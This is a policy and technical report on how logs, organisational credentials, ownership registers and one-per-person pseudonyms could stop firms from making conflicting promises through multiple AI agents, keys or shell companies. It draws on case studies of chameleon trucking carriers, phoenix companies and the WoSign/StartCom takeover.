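Credentials accomplish little if some suppliers accept keys without them. Suppose Ash requires a valid mandate and Cedar doesn't. The manufacturer can promise Ash exclusivity under a properly bound key, then buy from Cedar under a newly generated one. Because Cedar doesn't check for a mandate, Ash loses the exclusivity it was promised even though it made every check itself.

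In the workshop design that Hadfield and colleagues describe, an agent registers with a third party and receives an identifier that works like a licence plate. It reveals little by itself, but the registry can trace it to a legal person. Each trading partner can choose to ignore the identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's principal and the limits of its authority. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter requirements for riskier activities, such as opening a bank account.

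Optional checks make sense when the party that skips them bears the loss, but when a company breaks a promise of exclusivity or sells the same rooms twice, much of the loss can fall on a partner who did check. A log should therefore reject entries from keys that are not bound to an accountable organisation, and its members should agree not to make deals outside the log.

Liability rules could give Cedar a reason to cooperate. In card payments, who pays for a fraud can depend on how strongly the merchant authenticated the customer, and GLEIF suggests studying a similar rule for mandates. If the log's rules denied compensation to anyone who accepted an unbound key, Cedar would risk its own money by accepting one. It would still have little reason to protect Ash's money unless the rules also made it share Ash's loss.

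The checks cost money, mostly because suppliers need up-to-date information about which keys and credentials are still valid. GLEIF estimates the server time needed to check a chain of four credentials for each of 28 million consumer purchases a day. A server with recent information already in memory can check a chain in about a millisecond, so the day's purchases take about eight hours of one server's time. If it has to fetch the information afresh, each chain takes several seconds and the total rises to thousands of server-days. GLEIF expects real systems to need between tens and low hundreds of server-days.

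GLEIF also considers a million research agents that each make 10,000 tiny payments a day. Checking one of these payments could cost about as much as the payment itself, or more. A log could therefore require a full chain of credentials for forty hotel rooms or a year's supply of bearings, but probably not for a data request worth a few cents.

### A log that readers can search by company

Even if all three purchasing agents had valid mandates, an auditor could miss the conflict in a log that stored only keys. Ash would have the credentials that connect Agent 1 to the manufacturer, and Cedar would have those for Agent 3, but neither would have both. The log should check each chain of credentials when it accepts a promise and record the LEI with the promise. A search for the manufacturer's LEI would then return all three promises. Emirdag's log design records the operator's organisation but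 need not name the principal, so a broker's client could stay hidden.

A searchable log can also reveal conflicts within a single mandate. Suppose Agent 1 may commit up to $100,000 and promises to spend $80,000 with Ash and $80,000 with Birch. Each supplier checks the mandate and finds the promise within its limit. GLEIF distinguishes the terms of a mandate, which stay fixed, from its state, which includes how much of the limit the agent has used. On open payment networks, no single intermediary tracks that state.

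GLEIF lists several parties that could check a transaction against current limits, including the buyer's bank, the payment network, an identity provider and the buyer itself. A supplier who suspects the buyer would not want to rely on the buyer's own count. The log could provide an independent count by adding up the promises under each mandate, provided it contains every promise.

The licence-plate design makes such searches harder. Its identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each partner to protect its principal's privacy. Ash and Cedar would then see two unrelated identifiers, and the log could not link them to the same company without the registry's help.

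### Changing keys without losing the past

Companies have to replace keys when a thief steals one or an employee leaves. If the log treats the new key as a new identity, an honest company loses its good record, and a dishonest one can get rid of a bad record by reporting a theft. The log therefore has to attach the record to the company rather than to its current key.

The vLEI system does this with a key event log, a signed history of the keys that have controlled an identifier. The identifier stays the same when its owner changes keys. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the next key, so a thief who steals only the current key cannot take over the identifier by naming a new key.

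Replacing people is messier. Suppose the manufacturer's chief financial officer resigns and the company revokes the officer's role credential. The mandates the officer signed now depend on a revoked credential, so a successor would probably have to issue new ones. Filing promises in the log under the company's LEI, rather than the officer's identifier, keeps the company from seeming to start afresh when the officer is replaced.

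Whether a promise counts as valid must also depend on the agent's credentials when it signed. Otherwise the manufacturer could promise exclusivity to Ash through Agent 1, revoke that agent's mandate and then make the same promise to Birch, and the log would never show two valid promises at once. Because the order of the log's entries is fixed, neither the company nor a thief can later insert a promise before the revocation.

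Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. If suppliers update their information once an hour and the manufacturer revokes Agent 3's mandate at 9:05, Cedar might still accept a promise from Agent 3 at 9:50. More frequent updates reduce the risk but cost more, and GLEIF leaves open who should bear the loss in between. Blackburn and colleagues base the check on the transaction's risk, so a low-risk payment may rely on stored information while a high-risk one can require a live check. Whichever rule applies, Cedar should record what it checked and when, in case it later has to show that it acted reasonably.

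### Penalties that reach the company

Suppose the log contains proof that Agent 3 made a conflicting promise, and its members stop dealing with Agent 3's key. The manufacturer can replace the agent within a minute, so the penalty has almost no effect. If the members stop dealing with the manufacturer's legal entity identifier (LEI), all its agents lose business. An injured supplier can also use the LEI to find out which company to sue and where it is registered.

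MolTrust, a Swiss company that runs a registry for AI agents, has built a similar system that includes the rule from *Trust Without Trusting* that violations follow the operator. The registry also penalises new agents whose endorsements come from fewer than three lines of business, and it looks for groups of agents with nearly the same endorsers. It measures overlap by dividing the number of endorsers that two agents share by the number that endorse at least one of them. If two agents have nine endorsers each and share eight, ten endorsers are involved in total and the overlap is 0.8, the threshold for treating the agents as connected.

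These measures mainly target crowds of fake identities. An owner who splits promises between two keys could find different endorsers for each and score zero. MolTrust also requires two separate keys to sign every record of an interaction, which is meant to force a forger to steal a key, but an owner can generate both keys and act as both parties. The registry has been live since March 2026 with only dozens of agents, and *Trust Without Trusting* acknowledges that nobody has tested its thresholds against a determined attacker.

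The rule about violations is the most useful part for an equivocation log. It would be stronger if each operator needed an LEI, because an operator would then need another legal entity, rather than just another identifier, to escape its record.

Penalties on the whole company can be harsh. The manufacturer could lose its suppliers everywhere because of a software fault at one site. The log should therefore record which agent made each promise as well as which company is accountable for it, so that partners can distinguish one faulty agent from a company that repeatedly breaks its promises.

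### Binding agents to sessions or devices

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an ID to each running instance of an AI system, such as one chat session. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the ID to look up its safety certifications or find out whom to contact if it malfunctions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) treats linking an agent to a legal identity as a separate function, which it calls identity binding. An equivocation log needs identity binding more than it needs session IDs, because a company may run thousands of sessions a day and its promises would be scattered across as many identifiers.

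*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), an experimental draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, ties identities to hardware. Many computers have a security chip that contains a unique key from the factory, and the manufacturer's certificate shows that the chip is genuine. An agent proves that it has access to such a chip, and the registry allows only one identity per chip, so someone who wants a thousand identities needs a thousand devices.

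The registry would also accept weaker evidence, and trading partners could decide how much to require:

| Evidence | Resistance to fake identities, according to Drake |
|---|---|
| Security chip in a computer | Highest |
| Smart card or USB security key | High |
| Secure area within a processor | Medium |
| Virtual chip in a rented server | Medium, but none against whoever runs the host machine |
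| Software only | Lowest |

Tying identities to hardware is a good defence against large numbers of fake agents. If each identity needs a $50 USB security key, a thousand identities cost $50,000. But a second identity costs only $50, which is trivial for a hotel that can sell forty rooms twice. A business with ten servers would already have ten chips, so it could register ten identities without buying more hardware. The limit of one identity per chip also applies only within one namespace, a section of the registry. In an earlier version by Drake, the same chip could support identities in two namespaces unless their operators shared records or someone compared the chips' fingerprints.

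Identities in Drake's registry are permanent. An owner can disconnect a lost device, but the registry never deletes its identity, reassigns it or clears its reputation. This suits a log better than ERC-8004, which lets owners sell an agent's number together with its feedback. Someone could still sell the USB key itself, though. A more serious limitation is that the registry doesn't require a human operator or an organisation, and Drake designed it partly for agents that may have neither. An airline might learn that the same device has signed hotel promises for five years and still not know whom to sue.

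### What governments recommend and what companies use

Government guidance increasingly recommends that agents have traceable identities, but few rules require it. In January 2026, Singapore published a non-binding governance framework for AI agents that, according to *Trust Without Trusting*, calls for a verifiable identity for each agent and a record of whose authority it acted under. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on standards for agents in February. According to a related government paper, organisations commonly run agents under generic service accounts instead of giving them their own identities.

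Australian advice depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues warn that failures can arise between companies' agents where no single company's controls can reach them. The National AI Centre's *When AI agents interact* advises businesses that connect to anonymous agents to assume they might be attacked and to limit what their own agents can access. It thus treats anonymous agents as a danger to manage rather than refuse. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", but these are not yet law.

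The European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight and automatic logs in high-risk systems, but neither connects a purchasing agent's key to a company. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that EU law is still written as if only people and organisations act online, and calls for Europe to build an identity system for agents.

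GLEIF prefers to connect agents to the identity systems that organisations already have. It reasons that agents change too often, and combine too many pieces of software, for people to agree soon on what makes two agents the same. GLEIF runs one of those systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is convincing for an equivocation log. A supplier who holds a broken promise needs to know which company made it, but doesn't need to know whether the agent is still the same one after an update.

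The systems already in use cover only parts of the chain. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have processed secure payments by agents since December 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, so a website can verify that a request came from that agent, but the signature doesn't identify the customer.

The vLEI exists, but its use for agents is at the prototype stage. Kech describes Agent-Anchor, a runner-up in its category at a GLEIF competition in 2025, which lets a customer check during a call or chat that an agent represents the company it claims to. This protects customers from impostors, but promise splitting is a different problem because the company is genuine and has another key.

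### Keys that the company keeps to itself

A valid credential shows that a key belongs to a company. It can't show that the company has no other keys. Let $K$ be the set of all keys that the manufacturer controls and $B$ the set of keys with credentials that lead back to it. If every credential is genuine, then

$$B \subseteq K,$$

which means that every bound key is the manufacturer's. An auditor who wants to find all of the manufacturer's promises needs the reverse, that every key the manufacturer has used to make a promise is in $B$. No number of valid credentials can establish this, because a key outside $B$ leaves no trace in them.

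Under GLEIF's preferred arrangement, a company issues credentials to its own agents. This is practical because the company knows its agents best, but it also lets the company choose which keys to acknowledge. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* would add technical checks on each agent's model and behaviour. These wouldn't solve the problem, because the same person could pass every check with one agent and keep a second one hidden.

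Refusing unbound keys helps more than better credentials would. If the log accepts only promises with a valid chain to an LEI, the manufacturer can't add a promise under a key that it hasn't acknowledged. Every promise it makes in its own name then appears under one LEI. Website certificates work in a similar way. Major browsers reject certificates that are missing from public logs, so a website's owner can search those logs to find nearly every certificate that would work for its address.

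This doesn't catch promises made outside the log. Cedar might agree to a private contract because the manufacturer offers a better price for secrecy. Ash could ask the manufacturer to sign a declaration that it has listed all its purchasing agents and will buy bearings only through them. The declaration could be false, but if Ash later discovers the contract with Cedar, it can show that the contract contradicts the declaration. A court could treat that as much stronger evidence of deceit than two conflicting promises from departments that hadn't spoken to each other.

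Ash would still have to discover the contract. For physical goods, evidence outside the log may help, such as Cedar's lorries at the factory gate, an invoice or a payment from the manufacturer's bank account. An auditor with access to the company's accounts could compare its purchases with the promises in the log. A promise not to bid at an auction, or not to share data with a competitor, leaves less evidence of this kind.

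The manufacturer could also make the second promise in somebody else's name. An employee could sign as a private individual, or a friendly broker could buy from Cedar and resell the bearings to the manufacturer. A second company with the same owner could obtain its own LEI, issue a valid mandate to its agent and enter the promise in the log. Every signature and credential would be genuine, but a search for the manufacturer's LEI would not find the promise.

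## Can organisations be replaced as cheaply as keys?

The pump manufacturer's owner needs another company to hide a second promise behind genuine credentials. Forming one is quick and cheap. Companies House, the UK's company registrar, has charged £100 for an online application since February 2026 and usually completes it within 24 hours. Delaware's *Division of Corporations Fee Schedule* (2026) lists a fee of $110 for a limited liability company (LLC), a common form of small American business. Both registrars offer faster service for an extra fee.

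| Speed | UK company, online | Delaware LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | £100 | $110 |
| 24 hours | Usually included | $160 |
| Same day | £156 | $210 |
| Two hours | – | $610 |
| One hour | – | $1,110 |

The Delaware Division of Corporations accepts one-hour requests until nine in the evening.

A company that trades also needs an address, a bank account and, if the log requires one, an LEI. Even if all of this cost £1,000, a hotel that charges £150 a night would recover the money by selling seven rooms twice.

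Raising the fee has limited effect on this calculation. The British fee was £12 until May 2024, according to SME Web's *Companies House to double incorporation fee from £50 to £100*, and has since risen more than eightfold. That matters to somebody who forms hundreds of companies, but a party that makes conflicting promises needs only one more. A UK company pays £50 a year to confirm its details, so an owner could form one, keep it in reserve for five years and then present it as an established business for about £350 in registry fees, plus £13 to close it.

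If companies last longer than keys, it must be because they have things the registrar doesn't sell, such as licences, vehicles, staff and customers. Trucking firms have all of these, yet some still reopen under new names.

### Trucks with a new name on the door

In the United States, a trucking or bus company that crosses state lines needs a registration number from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA). The agency tracks the company's inspections, crashes and violations under this number. Owners with a bad record sometimes close the company and register a new one. Officials call the new company a chameleon carrier.

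*Motor Carrier Safety* (2012), a Government Accountability Office study for Congress, describes a bus crash that killed 17 passengers in Sherman, Texas, in August 2008. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had continued under a new identity. At that time, a company could reapply online with its old name, address and telephone number, and FMCSA had no process for detecting this.

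Some owners made little effort to disguise their new companies. In an earlier investigation, GAO found a new bus company in a California shop that had a banned operator's brochures and business cards on the counter. FMCSA had banned that operator for not paying a fine of about $5,000.

To find out how many such companies there might be, GAO compared about 326,000 firms that registered between 2005 and 2010 with every carrier on record since 1974. It flagged a newcomer if details such as its name, officers, address and telephone number closely matched those of an earlier carrier with a reason to hide, meaning a severe crash, a fine or an order to stop operating. The search found 5,640 suspects, or 1.7 per cent of newcomers. The yearly number rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, partly because more firms applied.

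A match can be innocent, because owners also start new companies after a divorce or a death in the family, and unrelated firms sometimes choose the same name. GAO therefore compared carriers that had a reason to hide with carriers that didn't, and found the first group roughly twice as likely to match a later newcomer. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, about half of the suspects had an innocent explanation, which leaves around 2,800 over six years. This estimate is rough. It would be too high if carriers with crashes on their record are bigger and so have more reasons to set up related companies, but the search would also miss any owner who changed every detail.

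Of the suspected firms, 18 per cent later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 per cent of other newcomers. The suspected firms' crashes killed 217 people in six years. Evasion may not explain all of the difference in crash rates. A firm that reopens probably has trucks and customers from its first day, whereas thousands of other applicants leave the industry soon after applying, and GAO didn't exclude firms that never operated.

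The penalties did little to discourage any of this. The fine for a first attempt to evade the rules was between $200 and $500, while an application for authority to operate cost $300. Officials told GAO that they couldn't simply raise fines, because a company with a large fine has more reason to abandon its identity instead of paying. The same limit applies to an equivocation log. An owner will prefer to start a new company once the penalty costs more than doing so, including the business lost in the change.

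### Proving that two companies are one

FMCSA could combine two companies' records, or make the new one pay the old one's fines, only after proving that they were the same business. The test for this varied by state. In Texas, a company that took over another's business was responsible for the other's liabilities only if it had clearly accepted them. In Florida, both companies had to have the same officers, directors and shareholders, so an owner could undermine the case by naming a spouse as the new company's officer.

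New York's rule is the most relevant to promise splitting. GAO reports that the old company had to stop operating before the new one started, and that FMCSA could struggle to win a case if the two had overlapped at all. The rule made sense for whitewashing, but an owner who splits promises between two companies has to run both at once, and so would have had a better defence than an owner who ran one after the other.

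These cases were also slow. After a 2010 ruling left it unclear whether state or federal law applied, officials in the agency's southern region needed six to twelve months for cases that used to take three to six weeks.

FMCSA found it much easier to investigate companies before approving them, because the applicant then had to supply the evidence. After the Sherman crash, it began to investigate every new bus company that carried paying passengers, and later every new household mover. Of 5,777 applicants up to May 2011, it approved 3,248 and rejected 1,408, not always for suspected evasion. Another 594 withdrew. The remaining 527 were movers that switched their applications to freight carrier, a category the agency didn't investigate in this way. Officials suspected that some switched to avoid the investigation. Similarly, if a log checked the owners of hotels but not of travel agents, some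 hotels would probably register as travel agents.

### What the regulator has done since

GAO reports that FMCSA began testing a similar matching method in 2013 and extended its checks to all new applicants, including freight carriers, in February 2016. These checks evidently did not solve the problem. In *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Launches New Anti-Fraud Registration System* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation complained that applicants had needed only an email address, a name and a physical address to register, and put the number of suspicious registrations at several thousand. Its new system, Motus, opened on 19 May 2026. Motus requires applicants to show a government identity document and scan their faces, and checks their businesses against outside records.

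FMCSA had already started the identity checks in its older system. By March, 7,979 users had failed, or 7 per cent of those who tried, according to FMCSA (2026). It classed 2,290 of them as likely fraud because the document was invalid or the photograph didn't match, and was less certain about the rest.

Checking faces should make it much harder to register under an invented name. But it can't stop a real person from registering a second company under their own name, or show that someone who passes the check is acting for another person. To detect these cases, the agency also has to look for links between companies.

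The change has also harmed honest firms. In September 2026, Overdrive's *FMCSA cleaning up Motus mess one carrier at a time* described truckers who had permission to operate but appeared as inactive in the new system. Brokers who relied on automated checks wouldn't give them work. A log that refuses unbound keys could similarly shut out an honest hotel when a registry makes a mistake, so the log needs a quick way to correct errors.

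Nobody knows how common chameleon carriers are today. The SAFE Act, a Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would require a new study and an automated tool to detect them. According to *Young, Kim Introduce SAFE Act to Crack Down on “Chameleon Carriers”* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026), agency staff would still make the final decisions, and applicants could appeal if the tool flagged them wrongly. The Trucker reports that the House version is now part of a larger transport bill.

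The bill's supporters are also worried about owners who run several identities at once. *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers*, from Harriet Hageman's office, cites press reports about a network of carriers linked to a crash that killed four people in Indiana in February 2026. Together, the carriers had 1,552 violations and 91 crashes. If an owner spreads a record like that evenly over a dozen registration numbers, each company has seven or eight crashes, and a customer who checks only one company will badly underestimate the danger.

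### Companies that leave their debts behind

Owners also replace companies to get rid of debts, a practice called phoenixing. Suppose a building firm owes money to its suppliers, its workers and the tax office. Its owner sells the vans and tools cheaply to a new company, moves the staff and customers across, and puts the old company into liquidation. The creditors still have valid claims, but the company that owes them money has nothing left.

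In 2018 the accounting firm PwC estimated for the Australian Taxation Office and two other agencies that illegal phoenixing had cost between A$2.85 billion and A$5.13 billion in the 2015–16 financial year. Unpaid taxes accounted for about A$1.66 billion, and unpaid suppliers for between A$1.16 billion and A$3.17 billion. The range is wide because these cases cannot be counted directly. A failed business can legitimately sell its assets to a new company with the same owner, and the paperwork can look much the same whether the owner planned to cheat the creditors or ran out of money.

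A trucking firm with a bad safety record wants customers to think it is new. A building firm with happy customers and unpaid creditors may instead want customers to recognise it as the same business. To address this, British law generally bars recent directors of a company that goes into insolvent liquidation from running another business with the same or a similar name for five years. Directors who break the rule commit an offence and can become personally liable for the new company's debts.

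Phoenixing shows that proof from an equivocation log doesn't guarantee compensation. Suppose the pump manufacturer makes its promises through a purchasing subsidiary with £1 of capital. Ash uses the log to find the conflicting promise to Cedar and identify the right legal entity. It wins its case but gets nothing, because the subsidiary can't pay. To rely on such a promise, Ash would need a deposit, insurance or a parent-company guarantee as well as the LEI.

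### Two certificate authorities with one owner

The best-known case in website security involves two certificate authorities, StartCom in Israel and WoSign in China. A certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular website, and each browser trusts the authorities on its maker's list. In 2015 those lists included both companies. That November WoSign completed its purchase of StartCom through companies in Britain and Hong Kong. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, required authorities to report a change of ownership, but neither company disclosed this one to it.

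Outsiders worked out the connection between StartCom and WoSign in 2016. They traced the chain of shareholders through company registers. They also found that anyone who changed one number in a request to StartCom's automated service could receive a certificate signed by WoSign instead.

Some of these certificates also had false dates. Authorities had agreed to stop using an outdated hash function, SHA-1, at the end of 2015, but some customers' old equipment still needed it. A certificate made in 2016 with a start date in December 2015 appeared to meet the deadline. Mozilla's investigators concluded that WoSign had backdated certificates this way, and that StartCom had done so after the takeover.

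In October 2016 Mozilla announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from both authorities. Apple and Google took similar steps, and Microsoft followed in 2017. StartCom announced later that year that it would close.

The penalty worked because it applied to both companies. If browser makers had rejected only WoSign's certificates, its managers could have kept selling through StartCom. It also helped that a new certificate authority has to pass audits and get onto every major browser's list, which can take years. A hotel owner who can form another company tomorrow would find it much easier to return to business after a similar penalty.

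Public certificate logs provided only part of the evidence. An authority can submit a certificate to a log before signing it, receive a dated receipt and include that receipt in the finished certificate. If a certificate has a start date in December but contains a receipt from January, the authority must have backdated it. The logs also let investigators look for similarities between the two companies' certificates.

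The logs didn't record who owned WoSign or StartCom. The two companies signed with different keys under different names, and common ownership doesn't make two certificates conflict. A search for everything WoSign had issued would have missed the certificates StartCom issued under the same owner. Investigators needed the company registers to know that the same owner was behind both sets of certificates.

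### Who owns the company?

A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls a company, directly or through other companies. If the log could look up beneficial owners, an auditor could find two companies with the same owner and compare their promises. How well this works depends on where the owner forms the companies.

A UK company has to name its "people with significant control" on a public register, including anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. Five relatives with 20 per cent each would all fall below that threshold. A relative who really runs the company might still qualify under other tests, but the company itself has to report that person.

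People who register a company in the UK must now also verify their identity, according to Companies House's *Register a private or public company (IN01)*. Verification became compulsory for new directors in November 2025, and existing directors had to comply over the following year. Each verified person receives a personal code to use when dealing with the registrar, which lets Companies House connect one director's companies much more reliably than by matching names and birthdays. In 2021, Australia went further and began to require every director to hold a single identification number for life, largely to expose people who repeatedly phoenix their companies.

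The United States has moved in the other direction. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, most small companies were supposed to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there still have to report. Someone who forms two Delaware LLCs therefore doesn't have to tell the federal government that both have the same owner. Even under the original rule the reports were confidential, so a supplier couldn't have searched them.

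Public access has also narrowed in Europe. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down a rule that had opened beneficial ownership registers to everyone, because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. Journalists and others with a legitimate interest can still get access, and a supplier about to sign a contract may have a good case for it. The operator of an automated log that checks thousands of companies an hour would find it harder to justify access.

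The LEI system has published data on parent companies since 2017. A company reports the parent that includes it in consolidated accounts, which combine the finances of a whole group, and the parent at the top of the group. An auditor could use this data to connect the pump manufacturer to its subsidiary. But if one person owns two companies directly, there may be no consolidated accounts and no parent company to report. Each company can then truthfully report that it has no such parent, and nothing in the LEI data connects the two.

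| An owner splits promises between | What an auditor could find |
|---|---|
| A parent company and its subsidiary | The link, in the LEI system's parent data |
| Two UK companies in the owner's name | The same person on the public register |
| Two Delaware LLCs in the owner's name | Usually nothing public |
| A company of their own and one in a cousin's name | Nothing, unless somebody reports the arrangement |

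The last two rows show the cheapest ways to split promises without detection. A log could accept only companies whose owners appear on a register that its members can search, or it could require owners to identify themselves to the log's operator. Either rule would exclude some honest companies, since many owners have good reasons for privacy, including their own safety.

### Following ownership and control

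Binding agents to organisations makes a new identity more expensive. A key costs nothing, while a company with an LEI may cost a few hundred pounds and take several days to set up. An organisation also has people behind it whom a court can fine, disqualify or hold personally liable, and who can't replace themselves as they can replace a company. These people may deter cheats more effectively than the formation fee does. But owners can keep control of a business while changing the legal entity, as the trucking firms, the phoenix companies and WoSign show, so a log that records only the entity won't link the new one to the same owners.

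The log should therefore record who owned and controlled each company when it made a promise, because companies change hands. StartCom was still independent when it issued its certificates in early 2015, so they should not be treated as WoSign's. If the log kept only the current owner, a buyer would appear responsible for promises made before the purchase, and an owner could hide a connection by selling one of the companies.

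An auditor who finds that two companies share an owner could take that as a reason to compare their promises. The shared owner wouldn't prove a conflict, since one investor may own 30 per cent of each of two hotels that honestly compete for the same guests. But if both hotels sell the same forty rooms, the shared owner becomes important evidence.

For exclusivity, Ash could ask for a promise that covers every company under the same control as the manufacturer, and for a list of those companies in the log. If a sister company then bought from Cedar, the promise would be broken, even if the manufacturer had not listed that company.

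Penalties need a similar rule. Mozilla rejected certificates from both authorities because the same people controlled them, and the log's members could likewise refuse any company controlled by someone responsible for a proven fraud. The refusal should extend to new companies that person forms, or they could escape it for only £100. It shouldn't automatically extend to a minority investor who had no say in the fraud.

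Members would still have to watch for companies that a banned owner runs through somebody else. They could look for the signs that gave away trucking firms, such as a telephone number, address or equipment from the banned company. An AI agent leaves fewer such signs than a fleet of trucks, but a company that sells real rooms or bearings still has to supply them from a physical place.

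## Can a party be held to one identifier without revealing who it is?

A log that records every company's owners would catch more conflicts, but it would expose a lot about people who have done nothing wrong. An equivocation log can work without their names as long as each party has only one identifier, and cryptographic methods can enforce that limit without revealing which identifier belongs to whom.

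### The case against compulsory names

Friedman and Resnick proved how much honest newcomers lose when names are easy to replace, yet they oppose a ban on anonymity. They point out that online support groups for people with AIDS couldn't function if members feared that acquaintances would find out. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) name people living under authoritarian governments as another group that benefits from anonymity. They also cite a ruling in which the US Supreme Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent".

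Companies also want privacy so that rivals can't infer their plans from their price requests. SpruceID's *Who Sent This Agent?*, adapted from a talk by the company's founder in August 2026, warns that attaching a principal's identity to every interaction would create a "distributed tracking mesh". The danger is real, though SpruceID sells digital identity systems and so has a commercial interest in the alternatives.

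Compulsory names also exclude people. Adler and colleagues report that around 850 million people have no official identity document. A guesthouse owner without one couldn't join a log that required it. Whoever issues identities also gains power over everyone who needs them. A hostile government could keep dissidents offline by refusing them credentials.

These arguments are stronger for speech than for promises that other people pay for. An airline that has paid for forty rooms has good reason to want to find the hotel. That justifies letting somebody trace a cheat, but not telling every trading partner everyone's name. The worries about exclusion and the issuer's power are harder to answer, because any limit of one identifier per party needs an issuer that can recognise people who have already enrolled.

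### A pseudonym that nobody can replace

Friedman and Resnick propose a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An issuer certifies one pseudonym per person in each arena, such as a marketplace or a group of forums, but can't tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. They explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper. Suppose Alice, who owns a guesthouse, wants to join a log of hotel bookings:

1. Alice generates a new key pair. The public key will be her pseudonym.
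2. She seals the public key in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, signs the outside under her real name and sends it to the issuer.
3. The issuer checks her signature and confirms that she has never had a pseudonym for this log. It then signs the outside of the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the letter inside.
4. Alice opens the returned envelope. She now has a public key with the issuer's signature on it, which she can show to anyone, and she signs her promises with the matching private key.

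The electronic version is called a blind signature. In the common form based on RSA, the issuer publishes two numbers, $N$ and $e$, and keeps a third, $d$, secret. To sign a number $m$, it computes $m^d$ and keeps the remainder after dividing by $N$. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power $e$, which gives back $m$. Alice hides her pseudonym $m$ by multiplying it by $r^e$, where $r$ is a random number, and the issuer signs the product:

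$$(m\,r^e)^d = m^d\, r \pmod N.$$

Alice divides the issuer's reply by $r$ to get $m^d$, a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen. For example, let $N=33$, $e=3$ and $d=7$, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 33 at each step. If Alice's pseudonym is 5 and she picks $r=2$, she computes $5 \times 2^3 = 40$ and sends the remainder, 7. The issuer computes $7^7$ and returns the remainder, 28, which Alice divides by 2 to get 14. Anyone can check the signature by confirming that $14^3$ has remainder 5. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, which other pseudonyms would also have produced with a different $r$.

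The issuer could still use timing to guess who holds a pseudonym. If Alice enrols at ten o'clock and a new pseudonym appears in the log five minutes later, it is probably hers. Friedman and Resnick advise waiting a random length of time before using a new pseudonym.

Alice can also generate ordinary keys, but in Friedman and Resnick's solution, players always defect against ordinary identifiers, so these are worthless. Choosing a certified pseudonym is a commitment, because Alice can't get another one and her record stays with her for as long as she trades in that arena. Other players can therefore trust newcomers immediately. In the model, this supports as much cooperation as real names do. It also avoids the drawbacks of entry fees.

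The same limit can prevent promise splitting, which the model leaves out, but only if the log rejects ordinary keys entirely. If the log accepted them on worse terms, Alice might still profit from using one to sell the same rooms again.

### Pseudonyms computed from a secret

With the envelope method, Alice has to go back to an issuer for every new arena. Newer designs let her enrol once and compute the rest herself. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe one for the European Union's digital identity wallet, an app that holds official credentials. Alice's wallet keeps a secret random number, the seed, and her credential contains a coded version of it. Her pseudonym is

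$$\mathrm{nym} = \mathrm{PRF}_{\text{seed}}(\text{scope} \,\|\, \text{index}).$$

A PRF, or pseudorandom function, always gives the same output for the same input, but its outputs look unrelated to anyone without the seed. The scope is normally the website's address, and each pseudonym that the site allows a person has its own index. If a log allows only index 1, Alice gets the same pseudonym there every time, however many phones or agents she uses. On another site she gets a different one, and nobody can tell that both are hers.

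The wallet also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that Alice has a valid credential and that the pseudonym comes from the seed in that credential, without revealing anything else. A code that exposes repeated use of a credential in this way is often called a nullifier.

Adler and colleagues would use nullifiers in "personhood credentials". These prove that the holder is a real person whom the issuer has not enrolled before, and neither issuers nor websites can link the holder's activity across sites. The credentials could also show that several agents have the same unnamed principal. Their example is a buyer who sends several agents with low offers to make a seller think an item is worth little. The trick would fail if the seller could see that the offers came from one person.

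However, Adler and colleagues want several competing issuers, so that no single one controls access, and they accept that a person could then hold several credentials. This is reasonable for a social network that is trying to keep out thousands of fake accounts, but an equivocation log fails if a party has even two. Porcelli (2026), in *Clear Human Web*, gives a formula for a related system. If issuer $i$ allows each person $k_i$ identities, the number of separate visitors that one person can be on a site is at most

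$$N \le \sum_i k_i.$$

If a log accepts credentials from five issuers and each gives Alice one, she can promise the same room five times, once under each credential. Friedman and Resnick recognised this problem and concluded that each arena needs a single issuer, unless the issuers share their lists of enrolled people. They suggested auctioning the monopoly, with fixed fees, deadlines and regular audits.

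### What people can use today

The largest system for proving personhood is World, which scans people's irises. Porcelli reports that World has verified about 18 million people by its own count, up from the 6 million that Adler and colleagues cited for July 2024. But it has struggled to persuade ordinary internet users to sign up, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026).

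World also has a toolkit for agents. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that a verified person can delegate their World ID to an agent without revealing who they are. One person can do this for several agents, and websites can still recognise that the agents trace back to the same person, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. An equivocation log needs this ability to link agents to the same person without revealing who that person is.

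EU countries must offer their residents digital identity wallets by the end of December 2026, and the wallets must be able to create a separate pseudonym for each website. *eIDAS2, the EUDI wallet and the GDPR (III)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), adds that websites can't refuse pseudonyms unless the law requires identification. But Porcelli points out that the current design lets people hold several pseudonyms on one site and delete them whenever they like. A limit is required only in a later version, so for now the wallets would not prevent promise splitting.

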